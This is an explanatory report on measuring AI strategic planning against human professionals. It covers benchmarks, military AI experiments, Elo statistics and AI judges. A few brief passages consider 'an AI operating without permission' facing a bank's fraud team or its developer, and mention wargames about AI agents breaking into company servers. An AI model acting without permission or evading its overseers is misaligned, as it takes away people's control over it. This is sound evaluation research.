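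The researchers connected only one model, from the Chinese company Zhipu, to the game itself. The model set the objectives, and prewritten rules carried out the plans. Averaged over 16 scenarios, it won 19% of its games against the platform's red demonstration program and 63% against the blue one. In one scenario, it won every game against blue and none against red. An evaluator who tested it on only one side would have misjudged its strength.

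Questions can still be useful if researchers check the scores against results in play. In *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* (2025), models' scores on a set of questions correlated strongly with their win rates in a game about concepts (average rank correlation 0.87). But the researchers had built the questions from records of the same game. Yin and colleagues offer no such check for wargames, where a plan has to work against many more replies from the opponent.

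### Opponents that follow a script

The built-in opponents in computer games are mostly scripts, programs that follow fixed rules. Scripts take almost no compute to run and give every model the same opponent. Results against them can also rank systems fairly well. *RTSGameBench* had four harnesses running the same model play one another, and they finished in the same order as they had against the scripts. That supports using scripts to compare systems, but it doesn't show how any system would do against a person who noticed its habits.

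Players can also learn a scripted opponent's strategy. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps in a set of new card games. AI models wrote complete strategies as programs, and models then played against those programs, either with or without seeing the strategy. Seeing it improved their results by about 0.7 chips per game. On five games small enough to solve exactly, the leading models played almost perfectly against a strategy they could read. When they couldn't read it, GPT-5.4 got 81% of the way from the worst possible reply to the best, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 71%. If fans have described a game's built-in opponents online, a model may in effect be able to see their strategy when it plays.

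Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues (2026), in *AdvPlan-Bench*, try to make the opposition tougher. They generated 150 artificial scenarios, fixed the blue side's plan in each, and gave the red side either one random reply or the best of several. Blue won 90% of the simulated fights against a single reply and 82% against the best of eight. The idea is a good one, because a plan that survives the first reply somebody thinks of may fail against the best of many. The numbers are less impressive. Each plan has a quality score,

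*q* = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

and red simply chooses its reply with the highest *q*, whatever blue's plan is. Blue's advantage is (*q*_blue − *q*_red + 2)/4, so it has to fall as red draws more replies, just as the tallest of eight people is usually taller than one person picked at random. Red's average quality rose from 0.163 with one reply to 0.313 with sixteen. That rise accounts for the whole drop in blue's advantage, from 0.518 to 0.480.

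An adaptive opponent would look for the weak point in blue's particular plan, as American did when it worked out how many passengers Vanguard needed to break even. Kapanova and colleagues tested no live AI model, and they say experts still need to validate the benchmark. They also found that one setting, the scenario's framing, had no effect until they fixed the code. Anyone who buys or builds a scripted opponent with adjustable "difficulty" or "style" should check that the settings change how it plays.

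### Known games and new ones

Known games have professionals, ratings and long records of play, but their strategies have also been widely published. A model trained on internet text has probably seen chess openings, recommended build orders for computer games and thousands of annotated matches. It can score well by repeating a memorized strategy without planning anything, and the score will then overstate how well it would do in a situation nobody has written about.

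Professionals memorise too, so a chess match between a professional and a model compares their memory as well as their planning. A new game removes much of that advantage from both sides, but the professional's existing record doesn't apply to it, so the evaluator has to measure the people from scratch. Even in a known game, models have to play rated people before their scores can be compared with human ones. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 39 models at chess, with Gemini 4 Carbon highest at 1648, but its scale sets the weakest model at zero, so 1648 isn't a human chess rating.

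*Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* gives an idea of how much familiarity matters. In atomic chess, a capture sets off an explosion that also removes nearby pieces. The researchers chose 200 positions in which the change of rules matters and asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for moves under both standard and atomic rules. The models' moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under standard ones. Typically, a model applied the new rule correctly at one point in its reasoning and then chose a move that ignored it. Some of the difference may arise because mistakes do more damage in atomic chess, and human chess players would surely do worse at it too.

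One remedy is to keep the game private. *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game, uses unpublished software and fresh maps, and gives the model the rules but no strategic advice. Its designers concede that anyone reading those rules would scout, then either attack with tanks or race to build the bomb. Fresh maps prevent a model from reciting a particular game, but it may already know general strategies such as the tank rush.

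Shadarevian and colleagues use a program to generate two-player betting games. It randomly chooses the deck, the hand size, the order of the phases (betting, auctions, simultaneous moves, peeking at cards) and the conditions for moving between phases, and it also writes the rulebook. Automatic checks reject games that run too long, favour one seat too heavily or contain branches that can never occur. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and the researchers picked 50 that differed from one another as much as possible. In one of them, which probably has no published guide, each player holds three of eight cards, may risk a chip to peek at an opponent's card, and at the end scores the sum of the ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king.

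Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches, swapping seats on the same deal to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models finished at the top, too close together to rank, while Llama 3.3 70B finished about three chips per game behind them. The ratings predicted the order of the models on ten fresh games with a rank correlation of 0.96. They also predicted results in six further games, including a market and a negotiation. A game's similarity to two textbook forms of poker made no detectable difference to how well it reproduced the ranking, so memorised poker probably doesn't explain the gaps between the models.

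Shadarevian and colleagues also measured how much the best action in each game depends on what happens later in the deal. The best model beat the worst by 1.8 chips per game in the third of games where later events mattered least, and by 5.0 chips where they mattered most. Higher stakes may explain some of the wider gap, but the result suggests that the stronger models are better at planning ahead within a deal.

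Each deal is short, however. The program rejects any game in which random play takes more than ten moves per player on average, and the models keep no memory from one deal to the next. The lack of memory also hides a weakness in the strongest models, which almost always made the same move in the same position. An opponent who remembered earlier deals could exploit that, even though the leading models broke even against perfect play in the games the researchers could solve. Having the same two players meet for fifty deals, with their memories intact, would test whether a model can hide its own patterns of play and detect its opponent's. No people played these games, so there is no human baseline.

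Changing the opponent in a known game is simpler than inventing a new game. *From Winning to Understanding* tests systems in 30-minute matches with "rule-style shifts", which its summary for general readers describes as opponents with different styles. None of the six systems was best at everything, and a system could follow human instructions precisely yet struggle against adaptive opponents. The paper presents the shifts as a test of robustness rather than a cure for memorisation, but varied opponents would catch a model that knew only one good opening. To catch a model that had absorbed decades of advice about Red Alert, the evaluator would also have to change the units, the costs or the map.

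The table matches types of contest to the parts of strategic planning that they test.

| Contest | Tests well | Tests poorly or not at all | Is there a clear winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long solo task, as in METR's measure | Setting nearer goals, recovering from one's own mistakes | Anything that involves an opponent | No contest, but a clear pass or fail |
| Questions about strategy, as in *WGSR-Bench* | Reading a position, predicting an opponent's next choice | Committing resources, revising a plan | Only where a question has one right answer |
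| Single deals of new card games, as in *GENSTRAT* | Inference from partial evidence, planning within a deal | Concealing habits, adapting to an opponent | Yes |
| Many deals against the same opponent, with memory | Modelling the opponent, concealment, adapting | Building towards a distant goal | Yes, after enough deals |
| Real-time strategy game against scripts, as in *RTSGameBench* | Setting nearer goals, scouting, committing resources | Concealment, revising a plan when the opponent adapts | Yes |
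| Long strategy game against professionals | Every part, within the rules of the game | Moves that the rules don't allow | Yes, but from few games |
| Many-sided game with talk, as in *Cooperate to Compete* | Modelling several opponents, alliances, deception | Planning separately from persuasion | Partly, since losers can decide who wins |
| Wargame with written orders | Every part, including moves nobody foresaw | Consistency over repeated games | Only if the players accept the adjudicator's decisions |

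## Setting up a fair comparison with professionals

In a contest between a person and a model, such as a Dallas game in which the person runs Vanguard and the model runs American, the person must be skilled enough for the result to be informative. Many evaluations use no people. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, counts 146 papers that give a human baseline (people's measured performance on the same task as the AI) and 305 that don't.

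A human score is of little use without an explanation of how it was measured. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for judging benchmarks, gives full marks only to designers who explain how they measured human performance, and asks whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for developers to report how many people took part, how they were recruited, what conditions they worked under and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers with no human baseline have to explain why and justify whatever they use instead. Differences between the tests matter a great deal in strategy contests, because a person and a model never take quite the same test.

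### Whom to recruit

"Airline manager" is too broad a description for the Dallas game. A pricing analyst, a route planner and a head of airport operations know different things, and only some of that knowledge helps in the game. The evaluator should specify both the type of work and the level of experience, for example at least five years spent choosing routes against a rival at the same airport.

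If the definition of a professional is too loose, the professionals' scores will usually vary widely. If scores rise with experience, a more senior group would probably have done better, so the average isn't yet a professional standard. If experience makes no difference, the game may not test the skills the job requires. Testing a group of beginners is another check, because a game that professionals play no better than beginners can't measure professional skill. The planning questions in *WGSR-Bench* pass this check, because experts scored far higher on them than ordinary players.

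The number of participants an evaluator needs depends on how much their results vary, but persuading the right people to take part is often the harder problem. Senior strategists are busy and well paid, so those who volunteer for weeks of play may be younger or simply fond of games. Recruiting through employers helps because they can release people during working hours. The evaluator should also compare the volunteers' experience with that of the people who declined.

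### Practice and information

A professional route planner who has never seen the game may lose money in the first few rounds just by misreading the screen. The professionals should practise against an opponent other than the AI under test until their scores level off. If their scores are still rising during the test games, the human baseline is too low. Models can also struggle with unfamiliar controls. When a model loses because the software keeps rejecting its orders, the fault may lie in its plan or in the manual it was given, so the evaluator should count the rejected orders.

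Equal information is difficult to arrange because people usually look at a map while a model reads text. The text may repeat every aircraft's exact range each turn, which a person would have to look up. A person can see on the map that two airports are close together, but a model would have to work that out. Giving both sides the same files therefore doesn't ensure a fair comparison. A better check is to give a second group of professionals the model's text version and see whether they do better than the first group.

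### Time, tools, colleagues and pay

The professionals should get about as much time as the real job allows, and some of them should get more. If their plans are much better with an extra hour, the shorter test was mostly measuring speed. Speed may be what a commander needs, but the evaluator should report it separately from the quality of the plans.

Professional planning can also take far longer than most tests. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes a US Naval War College game with over 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. Evaluators could not run many games of that size, but a one-hour test at a desk covers only a very small part of such work.

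The people in the test need a spreadsheet, which a route planner would have at work, and a way to keep notes, which a harness usually gives a model. Chatbots are harder to handle, because a professional who secretly asks one for advice turns the match into a contest between two AIs. The evaluator can ban chatbots for one group and supply them to another. The second group also lets the evaluator compare an AI with people who have AI help, as Barak and Edelman's argument requires.

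Staff officers plan in teams, so an officer working alone may not represent a headquarters well. Four officers who first meet on the morning of the game may represent it no better, and contradictory orders are a sign that they haven't learned to work together. Existing teams are preferable, though each one costs several salaries and still produces only one result per game.

Professionals paid a flat fee have little reason to think hard about their ninth game, and hurried moves late in the day suggest that their effort is slipping. A bonus for good results helps if it rewards the same thing the study measures. If only the tournament winner gets a prize, mid-ranked players have a reason to gamble, while the model still plays to maximise its average score.

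### Getting the AI's best play

Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, does for an AI what training and rest do for a professional. Small changes can make a large difference. After an Air Force planning experiment in 2025, Air University reported that a single adjustment to one tool's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. An evaluator who tested only the unadjusted version would have badly underrated the tool.

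A developer can also tune a model too closely to the test by adjusting it until it wins a particular scenario. The usual remedy is to tune on practice scenarios, freeze the system, and then test it on new ones. A large drop in performance on the new scenarios suggests that the tuning was too narrow.

The number of attempts also matters. If a model writes ten plans and an engineer submits the best, the result depends on the engineer's judgment as well as the model's planning. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which checks three developers' reports against STREAM, recommends documenting elicitation conditions in detail. For a strategy match, that would mean publishing the instructions, the harness, the computing budget, the number of attempts and any human help.

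### Hiding which player is the AI

People who know they are playing a machine may look for weaknesses they would never expect in a person, or give up early. In an online game, the evaluator can mix human and AI opponents, slow the AI's moves to a human pace and restrict chat. The evaluator should tell participants beforehand that some opponents are machines, and can ask them afterwards to guess which ones. If half the opponents were machines and about half the guesses are right, the disguise worked.

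Judges rating written plans shouldn't know who wrote them. The evaluators in *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (2026) scored anonymous reports in random order against fixed criteria. Military plans would also need a common format, because layout and tidy prose could reveal which plans a model wrote.

### The Air Force's DASH-3 experiment

In September 2025, the US Air Force ran an experiment in Las Vegas comparing AI tools with military personnel. It was the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH-3. Six companies and one of the Air Force's own innovation teams took part, along with American, Canadian and British personnel. The problems included planning an airstrike, protecting a disabled navy ship and investigating an unusual electromagnetic signal. Each answer was a "course of action", a sequence of steps meant to achieve the commander's goal.

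The results appear to favor the AI tools decisively. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley reports that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's. People took about 19 minutes, while the tools took less than one.

The experiment's conditions were hard on the human participants. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team that led the experiment, described many of the difficulties in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, allowed an hour to solve them and put everyone under stress. Most of the participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and naval forces. One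 participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

The data were also unfamiliar, because the organisers used unclassified approximations. The real command networks are classified, and certifying new software for them could take months. The 48% therefore comes from people working outside their speciality, in a hurry, with stand-in data. A practised staff in its own headquarters would presumably do better, but the experiment didn't measure by how much.

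Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The company with the best tool had reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. That is reasonable elicitation, but part of the 97% is due to the engineers' work. Breaking Defense mentions no similar help for the people, although a one-page table of missile ranges might have kept some of their plans from failing.

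An earlier sprint, DASH-2, which involved matching weapons to targets, gave a much closer result on accuracy. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, which is about 400 times faster per plan. But TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes a general involved in the programme who said that not all of the machine's plans were viable, and Air University describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. By DASH-3, the best tool's rate was twice the people's. The tools may have improved, the problems may have suited people less, or both, but we can't tell which from the published figures.

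The headline also compares the best tool with people in general. Suppose seven equally good tools each wrote 20 plans, and each plan had a 48% chance of passing. The top score would still be about 63% on average, through luck alone. This kind of luck can't explain 97% unless there were very few plans, but it does bias the comparison in the machines' favour. The Air Force could remove the bias by publishing the average for all the tools, or the score of the best human team.

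It is also unclear how the plans were rated. Breaking Defense attributes the ratings only to "the Air Force", and Henley doesn't identify the raters, their criteria or the number of plans, so the 48% could be 12 out of 25 or 480 out of 1,000. If the raters knew which plans came from the tools, their opinion of AI could have affected their ratings. Ohlund's team is developing the larger command system that such tools would plug into, so it has an interest in good results, though he supplied most of the caveats himself.

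A commander doesn't need every plan to work. If a team offers three plans, as people did in DASH-2, and each independently has a 48% chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is

1 − 0.52³ ≈ 86%

A team that could recognise its own bad plans would therefore close much of the gap. But this generously assumes that the three plans are independent, when one misremembered missile range could ruin all of them.

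The most serious limitation for measuring strategic planning is that neither account describes an enemy who responded to the plans. Staff did introduce bad weather by hand, closing airfields or delaying flights, but weather does not respond to a plan. The tools took account of fuel, timing, routes, risk and the mix of forces, and a plan could get all of these right and still fail when the enemy first responded. Vanguard's first Dallas timetable was viable in this sense, but it failed once American added flights.

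DASH-3 is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can draft plans faster and with fewer errors than people working under stress on unfamiliar problems. It is weak evidence about how such tools compare with experienced staffs, and almost no evidence about planning against an opponent. Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point.

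The Air Force has continued to study people working with such tools. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a later experiment. Researchers at the latest sprint collected data on the operators' workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*.

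### The Marine Corps "Mindgame" tournament

Unlike DASH-3, Marine Corps University's planned "Mindgame" tournament includes an opponent. Military personnel, defence civilians and contractors, and members of allied forces will play online against an AI built by the company Strategy Robot. The tournament runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Marine Corps' description of the AI as "not a scripted computer opponent". According to the announcement, it uses computational game theory, anticipates its opponent's actions and changes its strategy during the game.

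The tournament has two scenarios, a battle between two carrier strike groups and one involving a drone swarm. The software, Command Professional Edition, mainly simulates tactical and operational fighting, so the tournament will probably measure skill at winning battles more than skill at planning a war. MeriTalk reports that the university will prefer applicants who know the software or its commercial version, and will offer tutorials and practice sessions. This should reduce losses caused by unfamiliar controls, but it also means entrants may be better at Command than most officers. Some entrants will be civilians. The results could serve as a professional baseline only if the university reported entrants' planning experience separately from their experience with the game.

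Selected players can face the AI repeatedly, as long as enough software licences are available. They will gradually learn its habits, such as how it scouts or when it commits its aircraft. They will also have a language model to help them review their games and find their weaknesses. A player who starts with a 20% chance of winning and gains two percentage points with each game can expect to win 24% of the first five games and 54% of games 16 to 20, even if the AI's play doesn't change.

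If Strategy Robot updates the AI during the four months, a score from March won't be comparable with one from December. The university should freeze the AI or record which version played each game. An AI that adapts within a game may still start each new game with no memory of the player, in which case only the human learns from one game to the next.

The scoring is also a problem because it rewards people for playing more, even if they never improve. To enter the final standings, a player must complete at least five games in each scenario. The university then averages the player's five highest scores in each scenario and combines the two averages. If each game were simply won or lost, a player would need five wins in a scenario for a perfect average. The table gives the chance of getting five wins for a player who doesn't improve.

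| Games played | Wins 20% of games | Wins 30% | Wins 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 10 | 3% | 15% | 62% |
| 20 | 37% | 76% | 99% |
| 30 | 74% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Someone who loses 70% of the time will almost certainly have a perfect average after 30 games, while someone who wins half the time but stops after five almost certainly won't. The tournament's real scores may be more finely graded than wins and losses, but playing more games still helps, so people with more free time or better access to a licence will tend to rank higher.

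Best-five scoring also encourages gambling. A player can try a reckless attack that fails three times out of four and discard the failures, losing only time, whereas a fleet commander can't undo the loss of a carrier. The scoring is still a reasonable way to run a competition, since it keeps people playing and gives them a reason to experiment. But it makes the standings almost useless for judging the AI, because each player will contribute only the games in which the AI did worst.

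Marine Corps University uses a better design for contests between people. In the qualifying rounds for its Commandant's Cup, each pair of players fights two games at the same time, and each player takes one side in one game and the opposite side in the other. A scenario that favours one side therefore helps both players equally. MeriTalk doesn't mention a swap like this for Mindgame, where it would be just as useful, given how much the choice of side mattered in Yin and colleagues' wargame trials.

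Mindgame could still produce a valuable human baseline if the university published every game in order, with which side each player took, the player's experience and the version of the AI. The first five games would show how the AI does against people who have never played against it, and the last five would show how it does against people who have studied it for months. An AI operating without permission might face both kinds of opponent.

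## Scoring the results

Chess federations measure a player's strength with an Elo rating, and researchers who run AI tournaments have borrowed the method. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If it is *d* points in a player's favour, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players expect 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the figure to 0.64, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91.

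An evaluator can also run the formula backwards to get a lead from a match result. If *s* is the score per game, the implied lead is 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)). *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Stratego program won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against a world champion. Counting a draw as half a win, the program scored 17 out of 20, or 0.85, which implies a lead of about 300 points.

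The 20 results have a standard deviation of 0.28, so the standard error of the average is 0.28/√20, or about 0.06. The rough 95% interval is therefore 0.73 to 0.97 for the score and about 170 to 620 rating points for the lead. The lead's interval extends further above the estimate than below it because each extra percentage point of score adds more rating points as the score nears 100%.

Even this wide interval is crude. The single loss accounts for nearly half of the variance, and a draw instead would have raised the lower end from 170 to 220. Another standard method, which treats the score as 17 wins and 3 losses, gives an interval of about 100 to 500. Both methods assume that the games are independent, but Sokota and colleagues say their games were far from independent because the champion could adapt to the program from game to game.

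### One opponent or many

More games against the same champion would narrow the interval, but they would still measure the AI's win rate against only that player. Suppose the AI's true win rate varies among professionals, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With fifty games against one professional, the estimate of its average win rate against the profession would have a standard error of about 12 points. Splitting the fifty games evenly among ten professionals would reduce the standard error to about 8 points.

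*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) comes closer to placing a system within a whole population. Generals.io is an online war game in which players see only the squares around their own territory and try to capture the enemy's general. The researchers entered their AI on the game's public ladder for two months. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games, but only 70% of those against people rated 100 or higher on the site's scale. It won 189 of 256 games against one of the two top-rated humans and 32 of 50 against the other. The 95% lower bounds on those two win rates are 68% and 51%, so the 50 games are barely enough to rule out an even match.

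The researchers then recomputed the rating of every player on the ladder from 173,776 games. After each game, an Elo rating changes by *K* × (actual score − expected score), where *K* is a constant, so a rating reflects roughly the last 400/*K* games. The AI led the next best of 14,616 players by about 150 points whether *K* was 10 or 40. But the chance that another player deserved an equal or higher rating was 0.3% with *K* at 10 and 25% with *K* at 40. At 40, a rating reflects only about ten games, and among thousands of players somebody is usually on a winning streak. Evaluators should therefore publish *K* with any rating.

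### How many games a claim needs

Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is, which statisticians call 80% power. If a player wins a proportion *p* of games and there are no draws, the number of games needed to tell that player from an equal one is about

((0.98 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5))²

The table applies this to several win rates, and the last column assumes two days for each game, played one after another.

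| True win rate | Elo lead | Games needed | Time at two days a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | about 780 | more than four years |
| 60% | 70 | about 190 | just over a year |
| 70% | 150 | about 50 | about three months |
| 80% | 240 | about 20 | forty days |

Halving the edge between two systems roughly quadruples the number of games needed to detect it, so small differences are very hard to see in short tests. *RoboPhD* (2026) illustrates this by simulating three agents that solve 70%, 69% and 68% of problems. When each attempts 20 problems, the top two tie about one time in five. Elo ratings help by carrying results over between rounds, but with ten problems a round, the best agent still comes first only 44% of the time, compared with 33% for a random ranking.

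A wargame that takes days is too long to play 780 times. The Naval War College's Global 21 took nine days and produced one outcome. With only ten wargames, an evaluator can reliably detect only a very large gap, because a player must win at least nine to pass the usual significance test. Someone who would win 70% of games in the long run has about a 15% chance of doing so. If ten wargames between an AI and staff officers show "no significant difference", the AI could still be much better or much worse than the officers.

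Evaluators can get more information from each game by scoring progress as well as the final result, as the strategy-game benchmark CivBench does. But scoring every day of a nine-day wargame doesn't produce nine independent results, because a fleet that loses its carriers on the second day will probably do badly on the third, whoever is planning.

### Subtracting luck

In games of chance, an evaluator can remove some of the variation that comes from the cards or dice. Suppose a poker player is waiting for the last card. The player's position will be worth 100 chips if the card is good and −60 if it is bad, and each is equally likely, so the position is worth 20 on average. If a good card comes and the player wins 110 chips, 80 of them were luck (100 − 20), and the corrected result is 30. If a bad card comes and the player loses 60, the luck was −80 (−60 − 20), and the corrected result is 20.

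The corrected results vary much less than the raw ones but have the same long-run average, because the luck terms average out to zero. If the evaluator's estimates of what each position is worth are poor, the correction removes less of the noise, but the long-run average is still the same.

*AIVAT* (2016) can remove the luck in a poker AI's own randomised decisions as well, if the evaluator knows the probabilities. It also averages over the other hands the AI might have held, since the AI's opponents couldn't see its cards and would have acted in the same way. The method cut the standard deviation to about a third, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a similar reduction of 68% over a million hands that a small poker program played against itself.

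This correction turned an apparent loss into an apparent win for Pluribus, a poker AI that played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives the results in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the game's two compulsory bets. Pluribus lost 70 per hand before correction, with a standard error of 88, and won 48 per hand after it, with a standard error of 25. Getting the same precision from raw results would have taken about 124,000 hands. The corrected result is only just significant in a test of whether Pluribus was winning, and it narrowly fails a stricter test that allows for a difference in either direction.

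The correction also gives an evaluator a way to cheat. Kim and Sandholm adjusted the estimates of what positions were worth after seeing the Pluribus hands. They could then "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance that every player had won, and with other estimates that every player had lost, although one player's gain is another's loss. One set of estimates showed everyone winning about 2,000 per hand, when players regard 100 as immense. Evaluators should therefore fix their estimates before the match. Sandholm, who helped create Pluribus, is also affiliated with Strategy Robot, which is supplying the AI for the Marine Corps tournament.

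In a computer wargame, the same method could remove the luck of whether a missile hits a ship, because the odds are written into the software. It would need a reasonable estimate of what the ship was worth to each side at that moment, which is harder to estimate than the value of a poker hand. It can't remove the effect of a tired officer or a bad guess. It is also much less effective if the AI's developer won't disclose the probabilities behind the AI's choices. Without them, Kim and Sandholm's best estimate for Pluribus still had a standard error of 75.

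### Strong on average, weak against one opponent

Exploitability is how much a player would lose on average to an opponent who knows and targets the player's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a game, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, because no opponent can make money against that player on average. If the player instead throws rock 40% of the time and the others 30% each, an opponent who always throws paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, so the player's exploitability is 10 cents a game.

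A more exploitable player can have a higher average score. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors tournament is full of beginners who throw scissors 60% of the time, and rock and paper 20% each. A player who always throws rock wins 60% of the games and draws 20%, scoring 0.7 and leading the beginners by almost 150 Elo points. The unexploitable player scores 0.5. The rock player will rank far higher until an opponent notices the habit and wins every game with paper. Something similar happened in Go, where systems stronger than any human lost to opponents that targeted their blind spots.

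A loss doesn't prove that a player has a weakness. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program that won the great majority of its games against older Stratego programs. One of those programs occasionally beat it by sending out a high-ranking piece early to capture whatever it met. This gamble usually failed, but even a perfect strategy might sometimes lose to it.

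In a small game, a computer can measure a strategy's exploitability exactly by calculating the best possible reply to it, as Shadarevian and colleagues did for five of their card games. In a large game, the evaluator has to pay people or train a program to look for weaknesses while the AI stays fixed. A successful attack shows that the AI is at least that exploitable, but a failed one may only mean that the attackers gave up too soon, so the evaluator should report how long they tried and what help they had.

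The average score is the more useful figure when an AI operating without permission faces opponents that have never encountered it, such as a bank's fraud team. It is less useful against the developer, which may still have a copy of the model and could practise against it as often as it liked.

### When the ranking goes in a circle

Suppose that A beats B in 70% of their games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. If each pair plays equally often, all three score 50% and get the same Elo rating, so the formula predicts an even match for every pair and is wrong by 20 percentage points each time. A's apparent strength also depends on how the matches are arranged. If A plays 90 games against B and 10 against C, it can expect to win 66 of the 100 and will look like the best of the three, but if those numbers are swapped, it can expect to win only 34.

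Elo rates players on a single scale, so it can't represent a cycle such as rock beating scissors, scissors beating paper and paper beating rock. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) lists this among Elo's known limits. Ratings also depend on which players the evaluators include. Adding ten players who always throw scissors would raise the rating of a player who always throws rock, even though no one has improved. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes alternatives, including voting methods that treat each task as a voter ranking the agents. Another alternative, Nash averaging, rates agents by their results in a game where choosing an agent is a move, so adding copies of an agent makes no difference.

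A cycle in the results may also be due to chance. *Game Arena* (2026) had models play Werewolf, a game in which a hidden minority tries to deceive the rest. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles each on average, but the full set of 31,472 games contained none. A typical wargame study would therefore have far too few games to distinguish a real cycle from a false one.

The simplest precaution is to publish the result for each pair of players alongside the ranking. A cycle between people and AI would matter particularly here, because evaluators are tempted to infer the results of matches that were never played. An AI that beats a champion would probably also beat the ordinary professionals the champion beats, but a professional with an unusual style might do better against it than the champion did, and only a match between them would settle it.

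### Contests that somebody has to judge

A staff officer's plan for defending a port can't be scored by its outcome unless there is a battle for the port. Instead, each member of a panel of experts usually rates the plan independently, without knowing who wrote it, against criteria fixed beforehand.

The evaluator then has to check whether the raters agree more than chance would produce. Suppose two retired colonels each approve 80% of the plans. Even if they approved plans at random, they would agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 76%, that sounds respectable, but it covers only a quarter of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Statisticians call this proportion Cohen's kappa:

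κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

If two colonels scoring the plans rarely agree, a different pair might well have picked a different winner. High agreement doesn't prove the scores are sound either, because two officers from the same staff college may admire the same bad plan. The evaluator can include a few plans from real campaigns, with the names changed, and see whether the panel prefers the ones that worked. This check is imperfect because good plans sometimes fail, but it compares the panel's judgments with real outcomes.

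Raters who discuss a move before scoring it tend to follow the most senior person in the room. One wargaming practice avoids this by having everyone estimate the move's chance of success independently and reveal their estimates together. The adjudicator records the spread of the estimates and takes the median, which limits the influence of one extreme opinion.

Experts are expensive, so researchers increasingly have AI models do the rating. In *WARBENCH* (2026), three experts in military law broke legal principles down into checklists, and a model then applied them to other models' plans. This division of labour is sensible for legal questions, because a model can often tell from the text whether a plan mentions a hospital near the target. It is much harder to write a checklist that tests whether the plan would survive the enemy's response.

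### Wargame umpires and AI judges

Umpires in the Prussian *Kriegsspiel* of the 1820s used tables and dice to decide what happened when cannon fired on infantry. By the 1870s many had switched to their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, applies this choice between rules and judgement to AI judges. He also reviews earlier research, which found that such judges can favour longer answers and text they wrote themselves, and that their verdicts can depend on the order of the answers.

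Epstein used nine games about AI agents breaking into the servers of the company Hugging Face. Scripted players attempted 378 actions, each with a claimed chance of success. An adjudicator turned each claim into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept every die roll fixed and changed only the adjudicator. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the player's arguments added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. When the model Gemini 3.1 Pro set the target by its own judgement, it chose 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

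He then ran the same judges again on the same actions. When a judge could adjust the rulebook's target within limits, the second run changed 2.9% of outcomes for Claude Opus 5 and 6.1% for Gemini. When the judge set the target freely, the figures were 15.9% and 13.5%. The share of outcomes that changed was only about three percentage points higher when one model replaced the other than when the same model was rerun, and Epstein considers nine games too few to confirm even that gap. The judge's freedom to set the target made a larger difference than the choice of model.

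A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the reversals mostly cancelled out, and the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279. An evaluator who checked only the overall pass rate would have missed most of the reversals. In a match between a person and an AI, those 40 reversals could have decided who won.

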